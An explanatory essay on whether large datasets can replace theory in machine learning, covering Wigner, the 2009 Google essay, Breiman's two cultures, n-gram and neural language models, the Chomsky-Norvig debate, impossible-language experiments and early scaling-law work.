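# The "unreasonable effectiveness of data" in machine learning, and the limits of understanding what models learn

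## The claim that data can replace theory

Machine learning gets computers to make predictions by fitting them to examples, whereas older methods relied on rules written by programmers. Spam filters, translation programs and chatbots all depend on machine learning. Many of these systems predict well in subjects that nobody can explain well, especially human language, and their success has reopened an old scientific question about how well people need to understand a subject to predict it. The phrase "the unreasonable effectiveness of data" comes from the title of a 2009 essay in which three Google researchers argued that, for messy subjects, a large number of examples is more useful than an elegant theory. They adapted the title from a physicist's essay about how well elegant theories work.

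### Wigner's puzzle and the reply from Google

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, the physicist Eugene Wigner (1960) tells of a statistician who shows an old classmate a paper on population trends. The classmate asks about one of the symbols, learns that it is pi, and decides that the joke has gone too far, since population surely has nothing to do with circles. Wigner thought the classmate had a point. Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, and he had no reason from his observations to expect that it would prove accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent. Wigner saw no rational explanation for mathematics working so well in physics and called it a gift that physicists neither understand nor deserve.

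Wigner also described limits to the effectiveness of mathematics in physics. Laws of nature are conditional. Newton's law predicts where the planets will go given where they are now, but it doesn't explain why there are planets. Accurate predictions also may not prove that a theory is true. Wigner noted that the free-electron theory of metals describes many properties of metals and insulators very well, even though physicists regard it as a crude approximation. Much the same concern applies to machine learning, because a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with how the world works.

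In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) began with subjects that lack the simple mathematical laws Wigner described in physics. An informal and incomplete grammar of English fills more than 1,700 pages, and nobody expects to reduce it to a formula like *F = ma*. They proposed that researchers stop looking for such formulas and use data instead.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" refers to data that already exists "in the wild". Translating a sentence is much harder than sorting documents by topic, but translation programs succeeded first because translators' everyday work had already produced millions of sentences paired with good translations. Everyday work doesn't produce part-of-speech labels, so a researcher who wants them must pay experts, who disagree with one another. Writing knowledge down by hand costs even more. Project Halo spent $10,000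 a page to encode a chemistry textbook in formal logic, and at that rate encoding a trillion web pages would cost ten quadrillion dollars.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also argued that memorization is a good policy when there is enough data. The translation programs of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of phrases with their translations, and engineers added general rules only where they beat the memorized phrases, as they did for dates and numbers. Speech recognizers relied on n-gram models, which are tables of how often short sequences of words occur. Rare events were therefore worth keeping. Analysts with small datasets often discard them as noise, but odd phrases are collectively common on the web, even though each one is rare. The essay's boldest claim was that simple models with a lot of data "invariably" beat elaborate models with less. Its evidence included a trillion-word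 text collection that Google released in 2006. The essay favored this collection, despite its spelling mistakes and broken sentences, over the carefully labeled Brown Corpus, which had one million words. It also cited a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The program worked poorly with thousands of photographs and quite well with millions.

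A reader of the weblog The Noisy Channel doubted that last example, objecting that millions of photographs exist of the Eiffel Tower but only a few of most places. Norvig replied in the comments under the blog's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that the program needs no pictures of that street, since it generalizes from other streets. He was right about the program, but generalizing, unlike memorizing, requires some rule for which streets count as alike, and more photographs do not supply that rule.

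*The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), a magazine editor's cover story for *Wired*, went much further than the Google essay would nine months later. In it, Anderson wrote that companies like Google "don't have to settle for models at all" and attributed a similar line to Norvig. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called the line silly and denied having said it. He gave the example of a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips. Anyone who gives the next flip a 51.3% chance of heads is assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin.

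Fernando Pereira also objected to Anderson. According to *Chris Anderson* (2008), a post on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, Pereira warned that statistical algorithms "will just memorize the experimental data" unless scientific theories limit the hypotheses they can consider. This seems to conflict with an essay he co-wrote that recommends memorization. The two positions are probably compatible, because memorization works when the same items recur, as short phrases do, and a person who decides to store short phrases has already assumed something about language.

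### What a model is

A small example illustrates what Anderson thought companies could skip. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for an attempt to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, so that smog warnings could go out earlier. The statistician Leo Breiman, a consultant on the project, described it in *Statistical Modeling* (2001).

A model, in this setting, is a formula or procedure that turns an input into a prediction. The project used more than 450 weather variables. With only two of them, and with numbers invented for illustration, an ozone model might read:

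ozone tomorrow = 10 + 3 × (temperature today) − 5 × (wind speed today)

For a day of 30 degrees with a wind of 4 meters per second, the formula predicts an ozone level of 80 (10 + 3 × 30 − 5 × 4). The numbers 10, 3 and −5 are its parameters, which a computer chooses during training. The computer takes a day from the records, compares the prediction with the measured ozone (95, say) and scores the error, commonly by squaring it, which gives 225 here. The average score over many days is called the loss, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

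The days that the computer uses for this are the training set. Breiman's project trained on the first five years of records and kept the last two as a test set. A test set is needed because a formula with enough parameters can match every day in the training set, including flukes, and still be useless on new days. Doing well on new examples is called generalization. The ozone model generalized poorly. It raised too many false alarms, and Breiman considered the project a failure. Even a model that passes its test can fail later if the world changes. If Los Angeles had switched to cleaner cars, the old link between weather and ozone would no longer have held. This kind of change is called distribution shift.

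A neural network is a model that chains together many small formulas, called neurons. One neuron in an ozone network might compute 0.1 × 30 − 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −2.0, then pass the result through a fixed curve. A common choice is the sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. It turns −2.0 into about 0.12, the same step that Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses to explain the idea. The 0.12 becomes an input to the next layer of neurons, and the last layer produces the prediction. With 450 inputs and a single layer of 100 such neurons, the network has 45,201 parameters. Hardly any of them has a meaning as plain as that of the coefficient 3 in the short formula, which is three more units of ozone for each extra degree.

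Norvig tells a story in which a student, Sussman, wires a neural network at random so that it will have no preconceptions about how to play tic-tac-toe. His teacher, Minsky, shuts his eyes. Sussman asks why, and Minsky answers, "So that the room will be empty." The random network still has preconceptions, but nobody knows what they are. Such preconceptions are called inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

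A language model has the same parts as the ozone model but a different input. It takes the text so far and returns a probability for each word that might come next. Training compares the ozone model's prediction with the next day's reading, and the language model's with the word the writer actually used. Any text can therefore serve as training data without the need to pay experts to label it, which is the kind of data the 2009 essay recommended. The essay's distrust of abstract representations that have no counterpart in words has aged badly. Halevy and colleagues thought such representations were hard to learn and apt to lose information, but today's language models are neural networks, which work by building internal representations out of numbers, and most of these representations have no name.

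### Two goals and two cultures

Drawing on his years as a consultant, Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as the weather, into outcomes, such as ozone levels. Someone studying the box may want to predict the outcomes of future inputs or to learn how nature connects inputs to outcomes.

Breiman thought statisticians had split into two cultures. Those in the data modeling culture start by assuming a model of how the data are generated, typically a simple equation plus random noise. They estimate the model's parameters, check that it fits, and draw their conclusions from the parameters. Those in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the process that generates the data as unknown. They look for any function that predicts well and judge it on a test set. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture and 2%, including himself, to the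 algorithmic modeling culture.

Breiman complained that most statisticians' conclusions describe the model's mechanism, and describe nature's only if the model resembles it. He recalled a study of professors' salaries that fitted a linear equation to 25 measures of academic performance plus gender. The parameter for gender was statistically significant, and readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had shown that salaries follow a linear equation. Standard tests might not have revealed the problem. When Breiman simulated data with seven variables and made the true relationship increasingly nonlinear, such tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

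Breiman also made the more provocative claim that the algorithmic culture is better at extracting information. In one of his examples, he used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements on each. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard data model in medicine that turns a weighted sum into a probability, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest, in which many decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) each cast a vote, was wrong 12.3% of the time. To find out which measurements the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled them one at a time and recorded how much the errors rose. Two measurements stood out, and they were near-duplicates of each other. A different pair had stood out in the logistic regression, but when the regression used only that pair, its error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting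 survival for everyone.

The dataset is small, and the information is limited. A doctor can learn from it which measurements are informative, but not what goes wrong in the liver. Breiman also believed that accuracy usually requires giving up simplicity, which *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) disputes. He believed too that many quite different models often predict equally well.

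His 2% have since multiplied. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) searched titles and abstracts for the names of 255 techniques and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. Since about 2015, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every domain. Linear and logistic regression have grown more slowly than the literature in the health and social sciences, where researchers traditionally insisted on models they could interpret. The shift toward deep learning seems clear, although the search probably missed some regressions, which researchers may consider too routine to mention in an abstract, and logistic regression was still the most common single technique over the whole period.

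### Three meanings of "without theory"

Breiman's best result from his consulting years shows that the phrase "without theory" is ambiguous. The task was to tell from a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments, whether it contains chlorine. A decision tree got 95% right, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. No one had assumed an equation relating the spectrum to the presence of chlorine. But project members had first researched what traces chlorine leaves in a spectrum, and they used that chemistry to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions for the tree.

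People who make this claim may mean that a model is built without a domain theory, which is an explanation of the subject itself, such as a grammar of English or the chemistry of smog. Language models come close to this, because they make little use of the syntactic and semantic rules that earlier language programs relied on, as *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) observes.

People may also mean that there is no learning theory, no explanation of why the training procedure yields models that work on new data. Breiman badly wanted one. In 2001, a method called boosting, which also combines many simple predictors, worked very well, but no theory could explain why on datasets of realistic size. He titled a section of one paper "My kingdom for some good theory". Neural networks still lack such a theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues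 (2026) are optimistic about finding one, but they grant that no unified framework explains why or how these networks learn what they do. They also answer critics who say that the field needs a theory of data instead. They think it needs both a theory of the structure in the data and a theory of how a model learns that structure.

Finally, an account of the model may be missing, meaning a description of what a particular trained model computes and how. For example, nobody can follow a plurality vote of 100 decision trees by eye. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce such accounts for neural networks by taking the networks apart, but Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative.

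A person can have a theory of a domain without understanding why learning from data works or what a particular model does. In smog forecasting, for example, a chemist may know how sunlight turns trapped exhaust fumes into ozone two to three hours after the morning commute, but not why fitting a formula to old records should work or how a network with 45,201 parameters turns a weather report into a forecast.

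Now imagine a mathematician who has never heard of ozone. The agency wants a yes-or-no answer, alert or no alert, and trains a support vector machine, which draws the boundary between the two kinds of day so as to leave the widest possible gap. Only the days closest to the boundary, the support vectors, fix its position. For cases where such a boundary exists, Breiman cites a theorem by Vladimir Vapnik:

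expected error on new days ≤ (expected number of support vectors) / (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of training days. With 1,826 days and an average of 90 support vectors, the error on new days should average no more than about 5%. The theorem assumes that the days are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which real weather violates, since a hot day tends to follow a hot day. Where the assumption holds, the mathematician has a piece of learning theory, and got it without any chemistry and without looking at where this particular boundary runs.

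A clerk with the three-parameter formula can reproduce every prediction by hand and say exactly how much each degree of temperature adds, so he has a complete account of the model. But he cannot say why higher temperatures go with more ozone, or why a formula fitted to past days should hold for future ones.

When someone reports that data has replaced theory in a field, a reader needs to know three things: what the data achieved, on which test and compared with what; what theory still entered through the choice of inputs, the form of the model or the way people prepared the data; and what anyone knows about what the model learned.

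## Language from word counts, and Chomsky's objection

Eight years before the Google essay, two Microsoft researchers had limited time to build a better grammar checker. They trained existing learning methods on far more text than anyone had used for the task, before trying to refine those methods, look for new ones or give the program more sophisticated inputs.

### A billion words for *then* and *than*

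Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained programs to choose between words that writers confuse, such as *then* and *than* or *weather* and *whether*. Given a sentence with a gap, the program picks the word that belongs there. Earlier researchers had trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They tested the programs on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied none of the training text.

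They compared four learning methods. Winnow, the perceptron and naive Bayes all weigh clues such as the words near the gap and their parts of speech. The fourth method is simpler and only looks up counts. Given "colder ___ yesterday", it finds which candidate appeared most often between *colder* and *yesterday*. If neither ever did, it checks which appeared most often after *colder*, then which appeared most often before *yesterday*. As a last resort, it picks the candidate that is more common overall.

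Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of words, rose by roughly the same amount each time the training text grew tenfold, and was still rising at a billion words. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill reported that the worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with 1 million. This supports the 2009 essay's claim that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate ones with less. A better method was still worth having, though, because the card-index method was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion.

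The task was also a lucky choice because any well-edited text already contains the right answers, since its writer has chosen between *then* and *than*. Most tasks have no such ready-made labels. Banko and Brill estimated that checking part-of-speech labels on a billion words would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, though they hoped better tools could reduce this a great deal. They also tried labeling text automatically. They trained ten classifiers on a million labeled words, had them vote on unlabeled text, and added every case on which all ten agreed to the training data. The extra text helped only as long as the labels were good. For *then* and *than*, accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words labeled this way, but fell back to 95.9% with 500 million. With a billion correctly labeled words, it was 98.8%.

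No amount of text would have fixed some errors. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the useful clue was a word the program had never seen in training, which more data could help with. In 42%, the nearby words were not enough to determine the right choice. One example was "It's like you're king of the hill", where choosing between *you're* and *your* requires some understanding of the whole sentence.

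In *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), Curran and Osborne measured something even more basic, how common a word is. They went through 1.145 billion words of news in order, recalculating each word's frequency every 5 million words. For most of the very common words, such as *the* and *in*, the first 5 million words gave an estimate within about 10% of the final one. The estimate for *tightness* never settled, even though it occurs 2,652 times, because the word was very rare for a long stretch and then suddenly became popular. Newspapers report events in clusters, and writers and editors have favorite expressions, so words come in bursts. The usual guarantees about averages assume independent draws, so they don't apply. Curran and Osborne concluded that researchers with very large collections need to spend more time on their models.

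### What an n-gram model counts

An n-gram model extends the card index to every word of a text. It predicts each word from the *n* − 1 words before it, and its parameters come straight from counts. Take a training text of three sentences:

the cat sat on the mat
the dog sat on the rug
the cat chased the ball

With *n* = 2, the model uses only the previous word:

P(next word | previous word) = count(previous word, next word) / count(previous word)

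*The* occurs six times and *cat* follows it twice, so the probability of *cat* after *the* is 2/6, or about 33%. *Chased* follows one of the two occurrences of *cat*, so its probability after *cat* is 1/2. *Dog* occurs once, before *sat*, so the probability of *chased* after *dog* is 0/1, or zero. The model multiplies the probabilities of the words to get the probability of a sentence, so it gives "the dog chased the ball" a probability of zero, even though it is a good sentence.

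The remedy is smoothing, which takes some probability from the sequences in the training text and gives it to sequences that never occurred. The crudest version adds one to every count. Our text has nine different words, so the probability of *chased* after *dog* becomes (0 + 1)/(1 + 9), or 10%, while *sat* drops from 100% to 20%. Unfortunately, "dog the" also gets 10%. Another method, backoff, falls back on a shorter sequence when a longer one is missing, as the card index did. Here it would ignore *dog*, use the overall frequency of *chased* (one word in 17), and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

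More text reduces the need for smoothing but doesn't remove it. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows a quadrillion three-word sequences, and any collection of text will be missing nearly all of the sensible ones.

Google wanted such models for translation. Translation programs of that period produced many candidate sentences, and an n-gram model helped pick the one that read most naturally. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which produced up to 300 billion n-grams. They also introduced Stupid Backoff, a form of smoothing that needs little computation. As the training text grew, the quality of translations made with Stupid Backoff approached that of translations made with Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method. This is a good example of the 2009 essay's point that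 simple methods can work well with enough data.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) extends n-gram counting to sequences of any length. Most n-gram models stop at five words because the tables become enormous. For a text of 1.4 trillion tokens, the five-token table alone would fill 28 terabytes. Infini-gram instead stores the text itself, 5 trillion tokens, and an index of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the index, and counting them takes about 20 milliseconds. To predict the next token, the program finds the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the data and counts which tokens followed it.

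They tested the method with 360 billion tokens of training text, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test. The method gave the correct next token a probability of more than one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a five-token model. When it could match at least 15 preceding tokens, the figure was above 75%, but the typical match was only about six tokens long. It was good at finishing common phrases and words such as *hippopotamus*, but poor at producing the first token of a name, which takes some knowledge of what the passage is about.

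Counts also contained information that large neural models had missed. When Liu and colleagues averaged predictions from counts with those from neural models, perplexity was up to 73% lower than with the neural models alone. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### Why vectors replaced counts

In the three-sentence text, the words *dog* and *cat* are used in similar ways: both follow *the* and both appear with the verb *sit*. A table of counts cannot use this similarity, because it lists *dog* and *cat* as separate, unrelated entries. Banko and Brill had already suggested grouping similar words to handle clues that never appeared in training.

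Neural language models do something similar without fixed groups. They turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the other parameters. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to see the effect. Suppose that training has arrived at (0.9, 0.2) for *cat*, (0.8, 0.3) for *dog* and (0.1, 0.9) for *mat*, and that the score for *chased* as the next word is 3 times the first number minus 2 times the second. (I have made these numbers up.)

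score of *chased* after *cat* = 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.3
score of *chased* after *dog* = 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.8
score of *chased* after *mat* = 3 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9 = −1.5

The model then converts the scores of all possible next words into probabilities. "Dog chased" does not appear in the training text, but it scores nearly as high as "cat chased", while "mat chased" scores low. Adding one to every count could not distinguish "dog chased" from "mat chased" in this way. Because *cat* and *dog* occur in similar contexts, training pushes their vectors in similar directions, and they end up close together.

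The 2009 essay advised against abstract representations of this kind because they lose information, but that loss is useful. A vector for *dog* that preserved every difference from *cat* would not help with a sequence in which only *cat* had appeared. Vectors also make long contexts usable. Counting relies on exact matches, so changing one word six places back can leave almost no examples to count. GPT-2, the small 2019 model used in most of the experiments below, can draw on up to 1,024 tokens at once, and none of them has to match a passage in the training text.

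The drawback is that people can say less about the model. Anyone can check an n-gram model's prediction by looking up the passages that produced it, but this is impossible with a list of several hundred numbers that training has adjusted on millions of passages.

### Chomsky's objection and Norvig's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought this kind of success was the wrong goal. At a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about probabilistic models of language. Chomsky replied that there had been some successes and a lot of failures, and that the field had adopted a notion of success new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". On this view, a program may predict the next word very well without explaining anything about why languages have the rules they have. Chomsky has compared merely gathering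 observations to collecting butterflies, which he considers fine for people who like butterflies but different from research.

Peter Norvig, a co-author of the 2009 essay, answered in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He took Chomsky to be making five complaints, one of which was that engineering success is irrelevant to science. Norvig agreed that it isn't the measure of science but thought it was evidence, though not proof, that a model gets something right. He answered the complaint about butterflies by saying that scientists have always spent most of their effort on gathering facts. He went through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes and judged that every item was more about accurate modeling than about insight, though he admitted that he might be biased. I don't think the exercise proves much, because a paper on a better electrode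 can concentrate on measurements when other people have already worked out the physics.

Norvig granted that nobody can understand billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, but argued that people can still learn from where a model succeeds and fails. Chomsky's fourth complaint was that people don't choose the third word of a sentence from a table of probabilities. Norvig agreed that they don't, but pointed out that a listener gets a noisy signal and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant, which is a problem of probability however the brain solves it.

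The last complaint was that E. M. Gold had proved statistical learning of language impossible in 1967. Gold's theorem is, roughly, that if the possible languages are all those that a large class of grammars can generate, no strategy guarantees that a learner who hears only example sentences will ever identify the right one with certainty. Norvig replied that children don't face that task, and that J. J. Horning had shown in 1969 that probabilistic grammars can be learned to within any small error. Norvig accepted that people are born with some ability to learn language, but thought nobody knew whether that ability is specific to language.

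Two examples from Chomsky's early work make the argument more concrete. Consider these sentences, in which the dots stand for as many *ever*s as you like:

I never, ever, ever, … fiddle around in any way with electrical equipment.
She never, ever, ever, … fiddles around in any way with electrical equipment.

Swapping *fiddle* and *fiddles* makes both sentences ungrammatical. An n-gram model that uses only the previous five words can't determine which verb form is right when five or more *ever*s come before the verb. A longer context only increases the number of *ever*s needed to cause the problem. Even Infini-gram can't connect the subject to the verb if the run of *ever*s is longer than any in its 5 trillion tokens. Norvig accepted the criticism but said that it applies only to models that chain words together. A probabilistic grammar, which assigns probabilities to tree-shaped sentence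 structures, connects the subject to the verb regardless of how many words separate them.

The other, more famous example comes from Chomsky, who wrote in 1957 that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although no English speaker had ever come across either sentence or any part of one. He later called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, arguing that every new sentence would have to get a probability of zero. This is the same problem as with the dog that chased the ball, and smoothing solves it. In 2001 Fernando Pereira, who also co-wrote the essay, trained a model with word categories on newspaper text and found the first sentence 200,000 times more probable than the second. Norvig worried that Chomsky's sentence might have appeared in the newspapers, so he repeated the test on books published between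 1800 and 1954, using a cruder model with add-one smoothing and no categories. The first sentence was still about 10,000 times more probable.

Norvig was right about what probabilities can do, but Chomsky had also asked for an explanation. One of Norvig's own examples seems to me to support Chomsky. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with all the others. For *n* justices that makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes, or 36 for nine. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices is as accurate as the formula over that range. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45, while the table would have no answer. Norvig concedes this, and adds that the formula may help people understand the problem better.

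He still prefers probabilities because simple rules about language tend to be wrong. "I before E" fits 79% of the relevant cases in a trillion words of English. Adding "except after C" lowers the figure to 75%, because of words like *science* and *society*. He says a table of all four-letter sequences might be ten times more accurate, but it would offer no concise insight into how English spelling works.

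### Grammar tests and child-sized training

Norvig and Chomsky were arguing mostly about models that few people now use for language, but neural models make it possible to test some of their claims. The sentences about electrical equipment are minimal pairs, meaning that the good and bad versions differ in a single word. To test a language model on such a pair, a researcher gives it the words up to the verb and compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. A common measure is surprisal, −log₂ *p*. If *fiddles* has a probability of 1/8 after "She never, ever" and *fiddle* has a probability of 1/1,024, their surprisals are 3 bits and 10 bits, and the model passes because the correct form has the lower surprisal.

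A model can pass a test for a bad reason, such as a shortcut that happens to work on the test sentences. For example, a learner who sees "The dog is hungry" turned into the question "Is the dog hungry?" might conclude that the first *is* moves to the front. That rule fails on "The dog that is barking is hungry", where it produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?". The correct rule moves the *is* of the main clause, and applying it requires some representation of which words belong to which clause.

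Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a 2018 study in which recurrent networks, an older type of neural network, learned a shortcut based on word order. In 2025, other researchers trained models on the same data with a different, more realistic objective, and these models learned the rule based on structure. Futrell and Mahowald also cite probes (small models that read a chosen property from a network's internal numbers) and interventions that change those numbers. They conclude from this work that language models represent hierarchical structure, although the structures are sometimes wrong.

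Large models are trained on far more text than any child encounters, so it remains unclear whether they can learn grammar from the kind of experience children have. Chomsky once objected that no child could learn a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds, or about three years. Norvig answered that nobody thinks a child learns the parameters one at a time. A better objection is that models need much more text than children do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

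The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, removes most of that difference. Its two main contests limit the training text to 10 million or 100 million words, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains, and competitors try to do well on grammar tests. Models trained on child-sized text can perform strongly on such tests, according to *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026). Learning grammar from text therefore doesn't take trillions of words. But the tests leave out the biases that help in learning new words, such as mutual exclusivity, the assumption that an unfamiliar name belongs to the object that doesn't have a name yet. A model could score well on grammar and still learn very differently from a child.

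### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky argues that children learn language so fast because they are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints on what a human language can be. He holds that the rules of human languages depend on phrases and clauses, and never on counting words. In 2023 he wrote in the *New York Times*, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, they can't explain why human languages take the forms they do.

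Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by damaging the English text of the BabyLM collection in various ways and training GPT-2 from scratch on each version. They trained five models per language and compared each language with a control that was English or very close to it. The examples below treat every word as one token.

| Change to English | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes, for example | Result compared with the control |
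|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | very He bookshelf his messy cleans | Highest perplexity of all |
| One scrambled order for each sentence length | messy his very bookshelf cleans He | Next highest |
| First, third and fifth words, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf | Somewhat higher |
| Full reversal | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | Slightly higher |
| Verb ending four words late | He clean his very messy bookshelf *-s* | Almost the same |

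The last row is the most interesting because it contains the kind of counting rule that linguists consider impossible. Overall perplexity hardly changed, so Kallini and colleagues measured the surprisal of the verb ending. Surprisal was lowest when the ending came directly after the verb. The models also learned to predict the ending four words later, but less well.

"Mission: Impossible Language Models" also examined how the models predicted verb endings. The researchers gave a model the start of a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether it now expected a plural ending. In the early layers, the swap changed the prediction when made at the subject. From about the third layer on, it did so when made at the last word before the ending. The pattern was the same whether the ending came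 in its natural place or four words late, though models trained on the natural version developed it earlier. This finding is a small part of an account of how the model works, and it suggests that GPT-2 has no special machinery for natural rules.

Kallini and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 struggles with impossible languages and that Chomsky's claim was wrong. They suspect that the model favors information locality, where words that help predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

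Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. In 2020 they had found that recurrent networks learned subject-verb agreement even from partly reversed sentences. They point out that the hardest language in the 2024 study had no word order to learn, and that the next hardest was a collection of scrambled languages, one for each sentence length. Any learner would find those difficult. Their main point is that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. I think they are right, even though the claim of "equal facility" is literally false, because a preference for simple patterns over complicated ones doesn't amount to a preference for human ones.

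The replications have not settled the question. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six damaged versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, and chance would give 27. Swapping neighboring words made eight of the nine languages harder, but full reversal made seven of them no harder or even easier. The study split text into tokens differently from the 2024 study and used some different training settings. Ziv and colleagues admit that this might explain the different result, but argue that a real bias shouldn't depend on such details. Their count ignores the size of the differences, and many of the learning curves were almost identical.

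*Anything Goes?* (2025) also covers languages other than English, and reports no clear separation between real and impossible languages when the comparison is across different languages. According to a review of this work in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026), the models could mostly tell a language from its own damaged versions, but some real languages were harder for them than some impossible versions of other languages.

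McInnerney and colleagues then tested locality by itself. They made artificial languages by interleaving several unrelated strings of symbols, so that the nearest symbols didn't help predict the next one and the useful ones were always a fixed distance back. GPT-2 took longer to learn these languages than control versions with the same strings laid end to end, and longer still as the distance grew. But it always ended up within 1% of the lowest possible loss. The languages had only six symbols, so the result may not carry over to English, but it does show that a model can learn a language more slowly and still learn it almost as well as possible.

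Scrambling seems to harm larger models even less. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, report that scrambling by sentence length raised perplexity by 58% for GPT-2, but by 37% for a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters and 17% for a version of Qwen with 14 billion. For the Llama model, fully reversed English was very slightly easier than normal English. Jia and colleagues attribute this to model size, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Within the Qwen family, the increase stayed at about 22% from half a billion parameters to 7 billion, and only the largest model did better. More importantly, the larger models had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text. Such a model can treat reversed English as a code for a language it has already learned, whereas a child has to learn a first language.

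### What each side can still claim

Norvig's side can argue that learning from text doesn't prevent a model from learning grammar. Futrell and Mahowald say it is a mistake to assume that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. They note that people learn to speak from sound waves, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only sound patterns. Chomsky's 1957 arguments were valid against models that chain words together, but they don't apply to the models that replaced them.

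Chomsky's supporters can still ask why no human language puts its verb endings four words late. GPT-2 learns such a language nearly as well as English, so the model alone doesn't explain why. Futrell and Mahowald themselves say that linguistic theory best describes what speakers know about their language, and that language models don't replace it. The experiments also depended on that theory, because without the concepts of a clause, a subject and agreement, nobody would have thought of the late verb ending or known which of the model's internal numbers to swap.

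In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose altering a language model, for example by limiting its memory, until it has trouble learning the same languages that people do, and then asking whether people have a similar limit. The plan needs a reliable list of languages that people can't learn, and linguists don't agree on one. Adults in laboratory experiments are influenced by the languages they already speak, and raising a child on an impossible language to find out would be unethical.

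## Scaling laws: how error falls as data grows

Banko and Brill's programs improved by about the same amount each time the training text grew tenfold. Such a trend helps with planning only if we know how far it extends. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups measured such trends for neural networks and arrived at a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Formulas like this are called scaling laws.

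### From a trend to a formula

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) applied the 2009 essay's claim to photographs. Image networks had grown for five years, but researchers still trained them on ImageNet, the same collection of a million labeled pictures. Sun and colleagues used 300 million pictures from an internal Google collection. An algorithm had labeled them using web signals and user feedback, and it sometimes made mistakes such as confusing tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. About 20% of the labels were wrong.

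Training first on these pictures and then on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. On other tasks, such as detecting objects in a scene, each tenfold increase in pictures added roughly the same number of points. The network had to be large to benefit fully. In one comparison, the pictures improved object detection by 3 points for a 152-layer network but by less than 2 for a 50-layer one.

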